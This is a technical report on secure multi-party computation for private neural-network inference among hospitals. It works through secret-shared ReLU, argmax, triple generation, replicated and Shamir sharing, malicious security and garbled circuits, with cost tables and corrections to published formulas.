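| Quantity | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 13 | 35 | 234 |
| Carry into the top bit (XOR) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign bit (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, "not negative" (XOR) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m = b ⊕ r, opened | 1 | 1 | 0 |
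| r (arithmetic) | 0 | 200 | 56 |
| b (arithmetic) | 1 | 57 | 200 |
| u | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| v | 17 | 200 | 73 |
| w | 250 | 99 | 151 |
| ε = x − u, opened | 179 | 15 | 164 |
| δ = b − v, opened | 240 | 113 | 127 |
| ReLU(x) = w + εv + δu + εδ | 13 | 203 | 66 |

The result is 13 again, but the shares have changed from 35 and 234 to 203 and 66. If a positive number kept its old shares, each party could tell which neurons had fired. The product needs no rescaling, because b is a whole number and adds no fractional bits.

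Now suppose the value is −3, held as 90 and 163. The low seven bits are 90 and 35, which add up to 125, so there is no carry. The top bits are again 0 and 1, so the sign bit is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 and b is 0. If the next random bit is r = 1, shared as 77 and 180, the parties open m = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The first party computes 77 + 1 − 154, which wraps to 180, and the second computes 180 − 360, which wraps to 76. These add up to 256, which wraps to 0. Multiplying by this 0 gives two random-looking shares that also add up to 0. The parties opened m = 1 in both examples although the signs differed.

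The carry can also be found with a comparison. The low bits 35 and 106 produce a carry exactly when 35 is greater than 127 − 106 = 21. The first party knows 35 and the second party knows 21, so finding the sign is an instance of the millionaires' problem. *SecONNds* computes its ReLUs this way, and several protocols for this comparison take less work than a full adder.

### What a ReLU costs

With 64-bit shares, two parties and prepared randomness, the online costs follow from the gate counts in the last section.

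| Step | Bits per party, prefix tree | Rounds | Bits per party, ripple-carry | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit (181 or 63 ANDs) | 362 | 7 | 126 | 63 |
| Bit to arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 128 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Total | 491 | 9 | 255 | 65 |

Ten million ReLUs, about as many as fifty layers like the ResNet-18 convolution would need, therefore take 0.61 gigabytes per party with a prefix tree and 0.32 with a ripple-carry adder. The tree also uses up 1.8 billion AND triples, which have to be prepared.

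One such convolution takes 1.6 megabytes per party once the parties have opened the masked weights, while the ReLUs that follow take 12.3 megabytes with the tree.

The parties can save one round and 64 bits by merging the last two steps. They use shares of r, of a random number u and of the product ur, and open m = b ⊕ r and ε = x − u together. Since b = r + m − 2mr, the result is

xb = mx + (1 − 2m)(εr + ur).

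Every term on the right is now a secret times public numbers, so the parties can finish without communicating again. This reduces the prefix-tree version to 427 bits and 8 rounds. *SecONNds* merges the same steps using oblivious transfer, where each party's share of the sign selects which of two messages it receives.

### Fast and slow networks

Which adder is faster depends on the network delay and on how many ReLUs the parties compute at once. The times below assume a bandwidth of one gigabit per second and exclude local computation. A layer has 200,704 ReLUs, as in the ResNet-18 example.

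| Workload | Network delay | Prefix tree | Ripple-carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan, one layer | 20 ms | 0.28 s | 1.35 s |
| One scan, one layer | 0.1 ms | 0.10 s | 0.06 s |
| One scan, fifty layers | 20 ms | 13.9 s | 67.6 s |
| One scan, fifty layers | 0.1 ms | 5.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 scans, one layer | 20 ms | 10.0 s | 6.4 s |
| 100 scans, one layer | 0.1 ms | 9.9 s | 5.1 s |

For a single scan, the tree adder is faster when the delay exceeds about 0.85 milliseconds, as it does on nearly any connection between two hospitals. However, a hospital that tests its classifier on many scans can process them in one batch, which adds traffic but no rounds. At a delay of 20 milliseconds, the ripple-carry adder is faster for batches of about 24 scans or more.

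Demmler and colleagues measured how much the number of communication rounds matters by running the same task on a local network and over a link between the US east coast and Japan, which had a delay of 170 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 70 megabits per second. The task was to compare a biometric sample with 512 stored ones by computing the distance to each and finding the smallest. Their times include setup.

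| Method | Data sent | Messages | Local network | US–Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits only | 147.7 MB | 2 | 2.55 s | 24.6 s |
| Binary sharing only | 99.9 MB | 129 | 2.43 s | 39.4 s |
| Arithmetic for distances, garbled for the minimum | 5.0 MB | 8 | 0.19 s | 3.4 s |
| Arithmetic for distances, binary for the minimum | 4.6 MB | 101 | 0.21 s | 26.4 s |

Computing the distances with arithmetic sharing reduced the data by a factor of at least 20. On the local network, the method the parties then used to find the minimum made little difference. Across the Pacific, binary sharing took almost eight times as long as garbled circuits because it needed 101 messages, although it sent slightly less data.

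Mixing protocols can also make a computation slower. Modular exponentiation, a long chain of multiplications and divisions, took 0.9 seconds with mixing and 1.3 seconds with garbled circuits alone on the local network, but 35.1 and 6.7 seconds between continents. The mixed version had to run its steps in sequence, so the parties exchanged 353 messages instead of 2. Neural networks are better suited to mixing because all the ReLUs in a layer can share their rounds, but a very deep network with narrow layers is closer to the exponentiation example.

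AND gates with more than two inputs, like those in *SecureBiNN*, also reduce the number of rounds. *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2021), a four-party system, uses three- and four-input gates that need no more online traffic than a two-input gate. With these gates, a prefix adder takes half as many online rounds.

### More than two parties

With three hospitals, there are three arithmetic shares to add, which takes more than one addition. Knott and colleagues add the shares in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. They give the number of rounds for P parties as log₂ P · log₂ 2^ℓ, with log₂ P rounded up. The second factor seems to be a slip for log₂ ℓ, since a low-depth adder for ℓ-bit numbers takes about log₂ ℓ rounds and their summary of costs uses log₂ ℓ. With that correction, 64-bit shares take 6 rounds for two parties, 12 for three or four, and 18 for five to eight. In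 their speech-recognition test, the number of rounds rose when there were more than four parties, as expected from this formula.

The prefix adder also needs a lot of memory. When the GPU runs out, CrypTen switches to an adder that uses less memory but takes a number of rounds proportional to P. Knott and colleagues saw this with ResNet-18, where larger batches unexpectedly needed more rounds.

A carry-save adder avoids most of the extra rounds. It applies a full adder, which takes one AND, to the three bits at each position of three numbers. This produces two numbers with the same total as the original three, one made of the sum bits and the other of the carries moved one place to the left. For example, suppose three hospitals hold 13 as the shares 100, 90 and 79.

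| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| First share | 01100100 | 100 |
| Second share | 01011010 | 90 |
| Third share | 01001111 | 79 |
| Sum bits | 01110001 | 113 |
| Carries, moved left | 10011100 | 156 |

Both 100 + 90 + 79 and 113 + 156 equal 269, or 13 modulo 256. The parties process all bit positions in parallel, so the step takes one round. They then need only one prefix tree to find the sign.

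For 64-bit shares, three hospitals would need 63 + 181 = 244 ANDs and 10 rounds for a whole ReLU, compared with 9 rounds for two parties. Each hospital would send 1,234 bits instead of 491, mainly because it must send its masked shares to both of the others. Eight parties would need four carry-save steps instead of one, and 13 rounds in total.

Systems that assume an honest majority can avoid the extra addition. If one party knows a mask and the other two both know the secret plus that mask, as in the three-party rescaling protocols, the parties only need to add two numbers.

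### Maximum and argmax

For max pooling, Pentyala and colleagues compute the larger of two values with a ReLU:

max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u).

The parties can compute the larger of u and v as u + ReLU(v − u). If v is larger, the ReLU returns v − u and the sum is v. Otherwise it returns 0 and the sum is u. For more values, the parties compare them in pairs and then compare the winners, as in a knockout tournament. A 2×2 window takes three ReLUs whether the parties use a tournament or a chain, but with a prefix tree the tournament's two levels take 18 rounds, while the chain's three successive comparisons take 27.

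The parties compare two numbers by the sign of their difference, so the difference has to fit in the ring's signed range. In the 8-bit ring, 100 − (−100) = 200 stands for −56, so the parties would conclude that 100 is smaller than −100. A 64-bit ring has ample room for values of ordinary size. Knott and colleagues note that a direct less-than circuit is possible, but it would require converting both numbers to binary shares and running a further circuit.

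A classifier often needs to return only the most likely diagnosis, given by the position of the largest output (argmax). This reveals less to the receiver than the full list of probabilities. In a tournament of pairwise comparisons, the parties can use each comparison bit to select both the larger value and its position.

Alternatively, the parties can compare every pair of values at once. A value is the largest if it exceeds all the others, which the parties check by ANDing its comparison results in a tree. This takes 36 comparisons for the nine classes in the colon-tissue images that Stephanie and colleagues used, and 499,500 for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

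| Argmax for one image | Comparisons | Rounds | Traffic per party | Time at 20 ms delay | Time at 0.1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 classes, tournament | 8 | 36 | under 1 KB | 0.72 s | 0.004 s |
| 9 classes, all pairs | 36 | 10 | under 2 KB | 0.20 s | 0.001 s |
| 1,000 classes, tournament | 999 | 90 | 0.07 MB | 1.80 s | 0.01 s |
| 1,000 classes, all pairs | 499,500 | 17 | 23 MB | 0.52 s | 0.18 s |

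With only a few diagnoses, comparing all pairs is faster on both networks. With 1,000 classes, it is faster only for single images on a slow connection. For a batch of 1,000 images, comparing all pairs would take about three minutes on a gigabit line, while the tournament would take under three seconds.

In *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits*, Hannun, Knott and colleagues (2019) use the all-pairs method to choose a recommendation from several options, testing whether each score is at least as high as every other. If two scores tie for the highest, both pass. The protocol then multiplies the winners by a secret random ordering and repeats the procedure on the results to pick one. The choice is random because a fixed rule can leak information. For example, if the rule always picks the last of the tied options and the output is the first option, everyone who sees the output learns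 that there was no tie for the highest score. Knott and colleagues instead return the first of the tied values in their all-pairs version. This leaks the same kind of information, but exact ties between a classifier's outputs should be rare.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Some of the published formulas for these steps contain small errors, so they are worth checking before implementation. The most common error is in the conversion from binary to arithmetic. Knott and colleagues and Hannun and colleagues start the sum over the bits at b = 1 with a factor of 2^b, but the lowest bit needs the factor 2^0. Stephanie and colleagues repeat the error, as do Lee, Arastehfard and colleagues (2025) in *SecureV2X*, a system for private inference in connected vehicles. With the printed formula, 13 would become 26, and a "not negative" bit of 1 would become 2, so every ReLU would double its positive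 inputs.

Demmler and colleagues also start the sum at 1, although they number the lowest bit 0. Their two oblivious-transfer messages are in the wrong order, so the receiver would get the opposite of each bit.

Stephanie and colleagues, whose system is for hospitals, write ReLU(x) as x times [x < 0], where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition should be x > 0, as Knott and colleagues have it, because the printed version would turn 13 into 0 and leave −3 unchanged. The worked example uses x ≥ 0, which gives the same result because the product is 0 when x is 0.

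The hospitals can catch such errors by first running the protocol on made-up numbers and opening the result of every step.

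## Where the triples come from, more parties, and parties that cheat

With 64-bit shares, each ReLU uses up 181 AND triples, one multiplication triple and one random bit shared in both arithmetic and binary form. This report has so far assumed that the parties already hold this material. If two semi-honest parties generate it themselves, they send far more data than they do when using it.

### A dealer

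The simplest source of triples is a dealer, who draws a and b, computes c = ab and splits all three into shares. To save traffic, the dealer can give each party a short random seed. The parties expand their seeds into every share except the second party's share of c, which the dealer must send so that the two shares of c add up to ab. A 64-bit triple then takes 8 bytes of traffic and an AND triple takes one bit. For the ten million ReLUs of the earlier examples, the dealer sends about 0.4 gigabytes.

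The dealer learns nothing unless it sees the numbers that the parties open, so the parties must encrypt their messages to each other. If the dealer colludes with any one party, the two can recover the private values. In the first worked multiplication, the parties opened ε = 162 and δ = 215, and the dealer knew that a = 100 and b = 50. The colluders can compute 162 + 100, which wraps to the weight, 6, and 215 + 50, which wraps to the input, 9. They can likewise use the random bits from conversions to learn which neurons had fired. Adding more hospitals does not prevent this, since every computing party sees the opened values. The two can also do this years later, if the dealer kept its seeds and the party kept its messages.

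A dealer can also corrupt the result without colluding. If it deals shares of c = 137 instead of 136, the parties compute a product of 55 instead of 54, and semi-honest protocols have no step that detects the error.

### Oblivious transfer

Without a dealer, the parties have to compute c = ab jointly. With the same triple, they hold a as 30 and 70 and b as 240 and 66, so they need

(30 + 70)(240 + 66) = 30 · 240 + 70 · 66 + 30 · 66 + 70 · 240.

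As in the product of 6 and 9, each party can compute one of the first two terms alone, but neither can compute the last two, the cross terms.

Oblivious transfer solves this. The receiver picks one of the sender's two messages without revealing its choice, and learns nothing about the other message. For the cross term 30 · 66, the second party chooses using the bits of 66 (01000010). For each bit position i, the first party draws a random number s and offers s and s + 30 · 2^i.

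| Position | Message for bit 0 | Message for bit 1 | Bit of 66 | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 47 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 91 | 211 | 0 | 91 |
| 3 | 5 | 245 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 133 | 101 | 0 | 133 |
| 5 | 60 | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 222 | 94 | 1 | 94 |
| 7 | 148 | 148 | 0 | 148 |

The second party adds up what it received and gets 552, which wraps to 40. The first party's random numbers add up to 876, which wraps to 108, and it keeps −108, or 148. The two results are shares of 188, which is 30 · 66 modulo 256. Demmler and colleagues use this method, but their printed formula subtracts s in the second message instead of adding it, which leaves an error of 2s at every position where the bit is 0.

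A 64-bit triple has two cross terms with 64 positions each, so it takes 128 transfers. An AND triple has one position per cross term, so it takes two transfers.

Oblivious transfer is slow because it requires public-key cryptography. Oblivious transfer extension turns a few such transfers into millions using fast symmetric ciphers. At the usual security level, each extended transfer takes 128 bits of traffic plus the message itself. Demmler and colleagues shorten the messages to about half a ring element on average, since shifting by i positions pushes the top i bits out of the ring and they need not be sent. A 64-bit arithmetic triple then takes 2,568 bytes of traffic, about 80 times the 32 bytes for an AND triple.

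A ReLU nevertheless spends most of its preprocessing on AND triples, because it needs so many of them.

| Preprocessing for one ReLU, both parties together | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 181 AND triples | 5,792 bytes |
| One multiplication triple | 2,568 bytes |
| One random bit in both forms | 24 bytes |
| Total | 8,384 bytes |

In the online phase, the two parties together send only about 123 bytes per ReLU. For ten million ReLUs, the preprocessing comes to 42 gigabytes per party, which takes over five minutes to transfer on a gigabit line.

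### Homomorphic encryption

The parties can also compute the cross terms with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants without the key. The first party encrypts its shares, 30 and 240, and sends them. The second party computes an encryption of 30 · 66 + 240 · 70 + r, where r is a random number it draws, and returns it. The first party decrypts the result and adds 30 · 240, and the second party keeps 70 · 66 − r. These new shares add up to 30,600, which wraps to 136.

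Demmler and colleagues compared both approaches in batches of 100,000 triples. The table gives their averages for a 64-bit triple at the highest security level they tested. Paillier and DGK are homomorphic encryption schemes.

| Method | Traffic | Time, local network | Time, US–Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | 2,568 bytes | 0.027 ms | 0.22 ms |
| Paillier | 1,579 bytes | 5.0 ms | 14.6 ms |
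| DGK | 1,152 bytes | 2.0 ms | 6.3 ms |

Oblivious transfer was faster in every test, even across the Pacific, where its larger traffic was a disadvantage. These figures are from 2015 and cover separate triples. Newer encryption schemes have narrowed the gap, and *Overdrive2k* (Orsini, Smart and Vercauteren, 2019) uses one of them instead of oblivious transfer to make triples modulo powers of two.

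Encryption also needs less traffic than oblivious transfer for matrix triples. For a 1,000×1,000 layer and one input vector, a single oblivious transfer can carry a whole column of the matrix, which cuts the traffic from 2.6 gigabytes for separate triples to about 520 megabytes. With Paillier, one party encrypts the thousand entries of its share of the vector, and the other multiplies them by its share of the matrix and returns a thousand encrypted sums. Both cross terms together take about 3 megabytes but require two million multiplications on encrypted numbers. The parties have to repeat this for every input, even if they reuse the mask on the weights, so the 8 kilobytes per query in the earlier example covered only the online part.

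### Generators with little communication

Newer methods, called pseudorandom correlation generators, let the parties exchange short seeds and expand them locally into long random strings with the required relation. The version for oblivious transfer is called silent oblivious transfer.

AND triples gain the most, by a calculation from the figures above. The extension accounts for 2,048 of the 2,568 bytes for an arithmetic triple, and the messages account for the other 520. An AND triple has no message part, so its traffic almost disappears. The preprocessing for a ReLU would fall from 8.4 kilobytes to a little over 0.5, nearly all of it for the one multiplication triple. This would remove most of the additional traffic caused by the prefix tree's extra gates.

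The saving requires extra computation, and *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* describes the amount as substantial for triples that also protect against cheating. The generators can also produce cross terms directly. *ORQ* (2025), a system for analysing private databases, calls this form of randomness oblivious linear evaluation and builds each triple from two instances of it.

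None of these methods produces keys for function secret sharing (FSS), which computes a comparison in one online round. Without a dealer, two parties need one round of communication per input bit to make such a key. Most FSS systems therefore rely on a dealer, who must send much more data than for triples. BERT-Base, the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, needs 17.1 gigabytes of material from the dealer for a text of 128 tokens, and LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, needs 256 gigabytes.

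### Replicated sharing among three parties

Three parties can avoid triples if each holds two of the secret's three pieces. ABY3, which Mohassel and Rindal published in 2018, works this way. If the number 5 is split into 201, 77 and 239, as in the first section, hospital A holds 201 and 77, B holds 77 and 239, and C holds 239 and 201. No hospital can compute the secret alone, because each lacks one piece.

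Multiplying x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ by y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ gives nine terms xᵢyⱼ, and for each term some hospital holds both factors.

1. A computes x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, B computes x₂y₂ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂, and C computes x₃y₃ + x₃y₁ + x₁y₃.
2. Each hospital adds its part of a random sharing of zero.
3. Each hospital sends its result to one neighbour, so that everyone again holds two pieces.

To multiply 6 by 9, suppose the pieces of 6 are 100, 90 and 72, and the pieces of 9 are 77, 120 and 68.

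| | A | B | C | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three products | 6 | 216 | 88 | 54 |
| Part of a sharing of zero | 30 | 141 | 85 | 0 |
| New piece | 36 | 101 | 173 | 54 |

The sharing of zero is necessary because C receives A's result and already knows x₁ and y₁, so without the added 30 it would learn a linear equation in the two pieces it lacks. The hospitals generate these zeros without communicating. Each pair has a common seed. Each hospital generates a random number from each of its two seeds and subtracts one from the other, so all the numbers cancel in the sum. In *ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling*, Hu (2023) used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove this multiplication secure against a semi-honest party.

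Each hospital sends one ring element per product. For bits, XOR replaces addition and each hospital sends one bit per AND. Each hospital also sends only one element for a long sum of products, because it adds up its terms before sending. For a 1,000×1,000 layer with secret weights, each hospital therefore sends 8 kilobytes per input, including the first. The next table compares replicated sharing with additive sharing, where the parties make their triples by oblivious transfer and send masked shares directly to each other.

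| Sharing | Colluding parties it withstands | Online, 64-bit product, each party | Online, AND, each party | Preprocessing, product / AND, each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 2 parties | 1 | 16 bytes | 2 bits | 1,284 / 16 bytes |
| Additive, 3 parties | 2 | 32 bytes | 4 bits | 2,568 / 32 bytes |
| Replicated, 3 parties | 1 | 8 bytes | 1 bit | none |

Replicated sharing is fast because it assumes that no two of the three hospitals collude. Any two of them together hold all three pieces of every weight and every scan, and they can combine the pieces without sending the third hospital any unusual message. With additive sharing, the secrets are safe as long as one party stays honest, as *LRD-MPC* (2026), a paper on more efficient matrix products, notes. This advantage disappears if the hospitals get their triples from a dealer, because the dealer and one hospital can then read everything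 together. With two computing parties and a dealer, any two of the three can therefore read everything, as in three-party replicated sharing.

### Larger groups

Additive sharing needs much more communication as parties join, because every pair has to compute its own cross terms. A 64-bit triple takes 2.6 kilobytes of traffic between two parties, 7.7 among three and 141 among eleven.

In replicated sharing, withstanding t colluding parties requires the owner to make a separate piece for every possible group of t parties and give it to everyone outside that group. Five parties that withstand two need 10 pieces, and each party holds 6. Eleven parties that withstand five need 462 pieces, and each holds 252. *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring*, by Baccarini, Blanton and Yuan, extends the method beyond three parties, but the number of pieces limits it to small groups.

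In Shamir sharing, each party holds one number. The owner picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret and gives party i the value at i. With the polynomial 5 + 7z modulo 31, three parties get 12, 19 and 26. Any two of them can compute the line through their points and read off its value at 0, which is 5, but one party alone learns nothing about the secret. In general, a polynomial of degree d hides the secret from any d parties working together.

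The parties add secrets by adding their shares. They can also multiply secrets by multiplying their shares, but this doubles the degree of the polynomial. If the same parties hold 3 as 5, 7 and 9, from 3 + 2z, their products modulo 31 are 29, 9 and 17. These lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is 3 · 29 − 3 · 9 + 17 = 77, or 15 modulo 31, which is 5 · 3. To return to degree d, the parties mask their products and send them to one party. That party reconstructs the masked result and deals fresh degree-d shares of it, and each party then subtracts its share of the mask. This requires at least 2d + 1 parties, so fewer than half may collude.

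Rebuilding a value from such points involves division, but division by 2 is impossible modulo 2^ℓ, so Shamir systems work modulo a prime.

A polynomial can also carry several secrets at different points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, use this technique, called packed Shamir sharing, to do k multiplications with the communication of one. For convolutions, they pack the weights at the same position in k filters into one polynomial and k copies of an input pixel into another. For a fully connected layer, the k products in a polynomial belong to the same sum, and adding them up would normally take another exchange. They avoid this exchange by having the party that rebuilds the masked results add those results up before it deals new shares.

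They compared their system with Liu and colleagues' 2024 system, which uses plain Shamir sharing. Both work modulo 2^61 − 1 and assume semi-honest parties. The table shows results for classifying one small photograph with VGG16 over a simulated long-distance network with 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and a 40 ms round-trip time.

| Parties | Colluders withstood | Values per polynomial | Traffic per party, plain | Packed | Time, plain | Packed |
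|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 GB | 2.3 GB | 604 s | 787 s |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 GB | 1.7 GB | 610 s | 659 s |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 3.2 GB | 1.3 GB | 1,269 s | 1,045 s |
| 21 | 3 | 8 | 3.2 GB | 0.9 GB | 1,222 s | 814 s |
| 31 | 3 | 13 | 3.2 GB | 0.7 GB | 1,665 s | 1,034 s |
| 63 | 20 | 12 | out of memory | 0.7 GB | out of memory | 2,269 s |

Packing saved traffic in every case, but with 11 parties the extra local work slowed the computation. On a fast local network, packing brought little or no gain in the online phase. In the plain system, the average traffic per party hardly depends on the number of parties, but the time almost triples from 11 parties to 31. One likely reason is that a single party has to process everyone's masked products. Another is that Zhang and colleagues had only 11 servers, so parties in the larger groups shared machines.

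Packing also reduces the number of colluding parties the system can withstand. With 2d + 1 parties and k values per polynomial, that number is d − k + 1. For 21 parties, it is 10 without packing, 7 with four values per polynomial, and 3 with eight.

This scheme handles bits inefficiently, with or without packing. A single bit occupies a whole 61-bit number, and an XOR takes a multiplication, as it does on arithmetic shares. With 21 parties and protection against 7 colluding ones, Zhang and colleagues measured 7.75 megabytes of communication per party for 4,096 ReLUs, or 1.9 kilobytes per ReLU, compared with 61 bytes in the two-party protocol of the last section. Additive and binary sharing among 21 parties would use more communication than this scheme, about 7 kilobytes per party for each ReLU if the parties sent all masked shares directly to each other. But it would withstand 20 colluding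 parties.

Zhang and colleagues also had to replace one of Liu's subprotocols in both systems, because other researchers had found that it leaked private data. The original computed a chain of ORs in a single round, whereas the number of rounds in the replacement grows with the logarithm of the bit length.

### What a cheating party can do

Suppose that in the two-party multiplication of 6 by 9, one party adds 1 to its share of ε before the parties open it. The result is then too large by exactly y, because

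c + (ε + 1)b + δa + (ε + 1)δ = xy + (b + δ) = xy + y.

The parties get 63 instead of 54. The error equals the other hospital's secret input, so a cheating hospital that sees the final output may learn something about that input from how wrong the output is. The protocol therefore needs protection against malicious parties to keep inputs secret as well as to produce correct results.

With replicated sharing, an honest hospital can easily catch a false opening. Hospital A lacks one piece, which both B and C hold, so A asks both and compares their copies. A false result in a multiplication is harder to catch, because only one hospital computed it. De Viti and colleagues describe the usual remedy for AND gates. The hospitals make AND triples with the semi-honest protocol, use them to check the real gates, and stop if any values disagree.

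Four parties can do this with much less traffic. Tetrad, a system by Koti and colleagues, withstands one malicious party out of four. It splits each value into three random masks and the masked value, and each party lacks exactly one of these pieces. Computing a sum of products of any length requires sending five ring elements in total, including rescaling and preprocessing. By their count, the malicious version of ABY3 sends 21 elements for each product in the sum, before rescaling. For the ResNet-18 convolution, with 576 products per output, ABY3 would send about 19 gigabytes and Tetrad 8 megabytes. Later three-party systems also made communication independent of the sum's length, but they need 18 elements with rescaling.

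A protocol that only detects cheating lets the cheater see the output and then stop the others from getting it. Tetrad, a four-party protocol, guarantees that either all parties receive the output or none do. Two variants always deliver the correct output, and Koti and colleagues recommend them for uses such as healthcare, where a failed run could do harm. In large computations, one of these variants sends no more data than the basic version. However, the hospitals would need a fourth party, and any two of the four could still collude to read everything.

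### Authentication tags

If all parties but one may be malicious, no honest party can rely on another party's copy of a share to detect cheating. Instead, the parties hold shares of a random key α that nobody knows, and for each secret x they also hold shares of a tag αx. After opening x, they check it against the tag without revealing α. To pass the check, a party that changes x by e must change the tag by αe, which it can't compute because it doesn't know α. The tags of two secrets add up to the tag of their sum, so additions still need no messages.

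This works well modulo a large prime p, where a cheater's guess is right with probability 1/p. It fails in a ring such as the integers modulo 256, where a cheater can flip a value's sign by adding 128. The tag then has to change by 128α, which is 0 if α is even and 128 if α is odd, so the cheater guesses the right change half the time.

Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018), in *SPDZ2k*, solved this by adding s extra bits, so that the parties hold values and tags modulo 2^(ℓ+s) but rely only on the lowest ℓ bits. With ℓ = 8 and s = 8, the numbers have 16 bits. The term 128α then takes a different value for each of the 256 possible keys, so the cheater has one chance in 256 of succeeding. With ℓ = 64 and s = 64, each party stores 128 bits for its share of a value and 128 for its share of the tag, four times as much as a semi-honest party. Escudero, Xing and Yuan, in *More Efficient Dishonest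 Majority Secure Computation over Z2k via Galois Rings*, replace the extra bits with a different extension of the ring.

The ring version is faster online than the prime version despite its longer numbers, partly because ordinary processors compute modulo powers of two. *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*, by Damgård, Escudero and colleagues, reports speedups of four to six times for multiplications and comparisons.

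Tags add proportionally more data to single bits than to longer values, because a tag must be too long to guess however short the value is. A 64-bit number needs one tag, but 64 separately shared bits need 64 tags. In the scheme of Damgård and colleagues, a shared bit and its tag each take s + 1 bits per party. With s = 64, each party holds 130 bits for every shared bit, compared with one bit in the semi-honest protocol.

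The online traffic grows much less. Damgård and colleagues count 376 bits per party and 8 rounds to find the sign of a 64-bit number, close to the 362 bits of the semi-honest prefix tree. Making the AND triples is the larger burden. The parties normally check a triple by using up a second one, but in this ring protocol that check requires long numbers. Damgård and colleagues therefore make the triples with an older protocol for bits and convert the tags, at more than 250,000 triples per second. Each sign takes 124 triples, so preprocessing for ten million signs would take up to 83 minutes.

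### What actively secure inference costs

Recent two-party systems combine tags with FSS to save rounds. One is *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025), which *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the state of the art for two parties when either may be malicious. *LightShark* offers smaller keys for the comparisons.

The 2026 work on trusted hardware estimates the overhead with a performance model instead of measuring SHARK itself. It also considers having a protected module on a chip in each server act as the dealer, so that no keys have to be sent over the network. All figures are for one BERT-Base query on a local network.

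| | Preprocessing traffic | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest, keys from a dealer | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s |
| Malicious, keys from a dealer, modelled on SHARK | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s |
| Semi-honest, protected module as dealer | 0.1 GB | 1.4 s |
| Malicious, protected module as dealer | under 1 MB | 3.8 s |

Malicious security therefore multiplies the running time by 2.3 with a dealer and by 2.7 with the modules. With a dealer, delivering the keys takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds. With the modules, most of the extra time goes into the linear layers, because every number has three tags and each matrix product runs four times. The modules work modulo 2^61 − 1 because their tag check would not be safe modulo 2^64.

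The modules shift the trust to the hardware. Each module holds the masks and receives the masked values, so an attacker who breaks into one can read everything, as can a dealer who colludes with a party. The designers concede that FSS then adds no formal secrecy over letting the module evaluate the function directly.

*Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead protects FSS against malicious parties without a dealer. For transformers, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that their maliciously secure system, Mosformer, matches or beats semi-honest systems such as BOLT and BumbleBee on BERT and GPT-2, a claim that covers only the online phase.

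Tags show that the parties computed correctly on their inputs, but not that those inputs were valid. For example, in the private embedding lookup, the data owner shares a vector with a single 1 to select a row of the table. A malicious owner could share a different vector and obtain any combination of rows. Damgård and colleagues found the same weakness in a protocol for decision trees and fixed it with two checks. For each entry v, the parties compute v(1 − v) and open the result, which is 0 only if v is 0 or 1. Then they open the sum of the entries, which must be 1. For the smallest GPT-2, this adds 50,257 multiplications of secrets per token.

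## Other ways to compare two secrets

To evaluate a ReLU, the parties convert a number to bits only to get its sign bit. Maeng and Suh (2024), in *Accelerating ReLU for MPC-Based Private Inference with a Communication-Efficient Sign Estimation*, found that the binary adder caused 83 percent of a ReLU's traffic in CrypTen, and the multiplication by the sign only 7 percent. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from finding the sign with less communication than a full adder takes.

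With two parties, the sign of a shared value depends on a carry, which the parties can find by comparing two numbers, one known to each. If 13 is shared as 35 and 234 modulo 256, they compare 35 and 21.

### Garbled circuits

Yao's garbled circuits are the oldest way to compare two secrets. One party, the garbler, encrypts a circuit, and the other, the evaluator, runs it without learning what it computes.

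1. For every wire in the circuit, the garbler draws two random 128-bit keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1.
2. For every AND gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, and shuffles the four results.
3. It sends the evaluator these tables and the keys for its own input bits.
4. The evaluator gets the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, so the garbler does not learn the bits.
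5. The evaluator decrypts one row per gate, because it holds one key per wire, and ends up with one key for the output.

XOR gates need no table. The garbler makes the two keys of every wire differ by the same secret number, so the evaluator can XOR its two input keys to get the right output key. Other tricks shrink the table of an AND gate from four rows to two, which gives the 256 bits per gate mentioned earlier.

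The evaluator works through the gates on its own, so the depth of the circuit adds no rounds. The parties can therefore use the ripple-carry adder, which has 63 ANDs, instead of the prefix tree, which has 181. The whole ReLU takes two rounds and, by the formula that Rathee and colleagues give, 65,024 bits (8.1 kilobytes) of communication for a 64-bit number. For the 200,704 outputs of the ResNet-18 convolution, that is 1.6 gigabytes. On a gigabit line, two hospitals 20 milliseconds apart would wait 40 milliseconds for the rounds and 13 seconds for the data.

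The garbler can send the tables before the inputs are known if the evaluator can store them. *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) puts the remaining online traffic at 256 bits per input bit, or 2 kilobytes for a 64-bit number.

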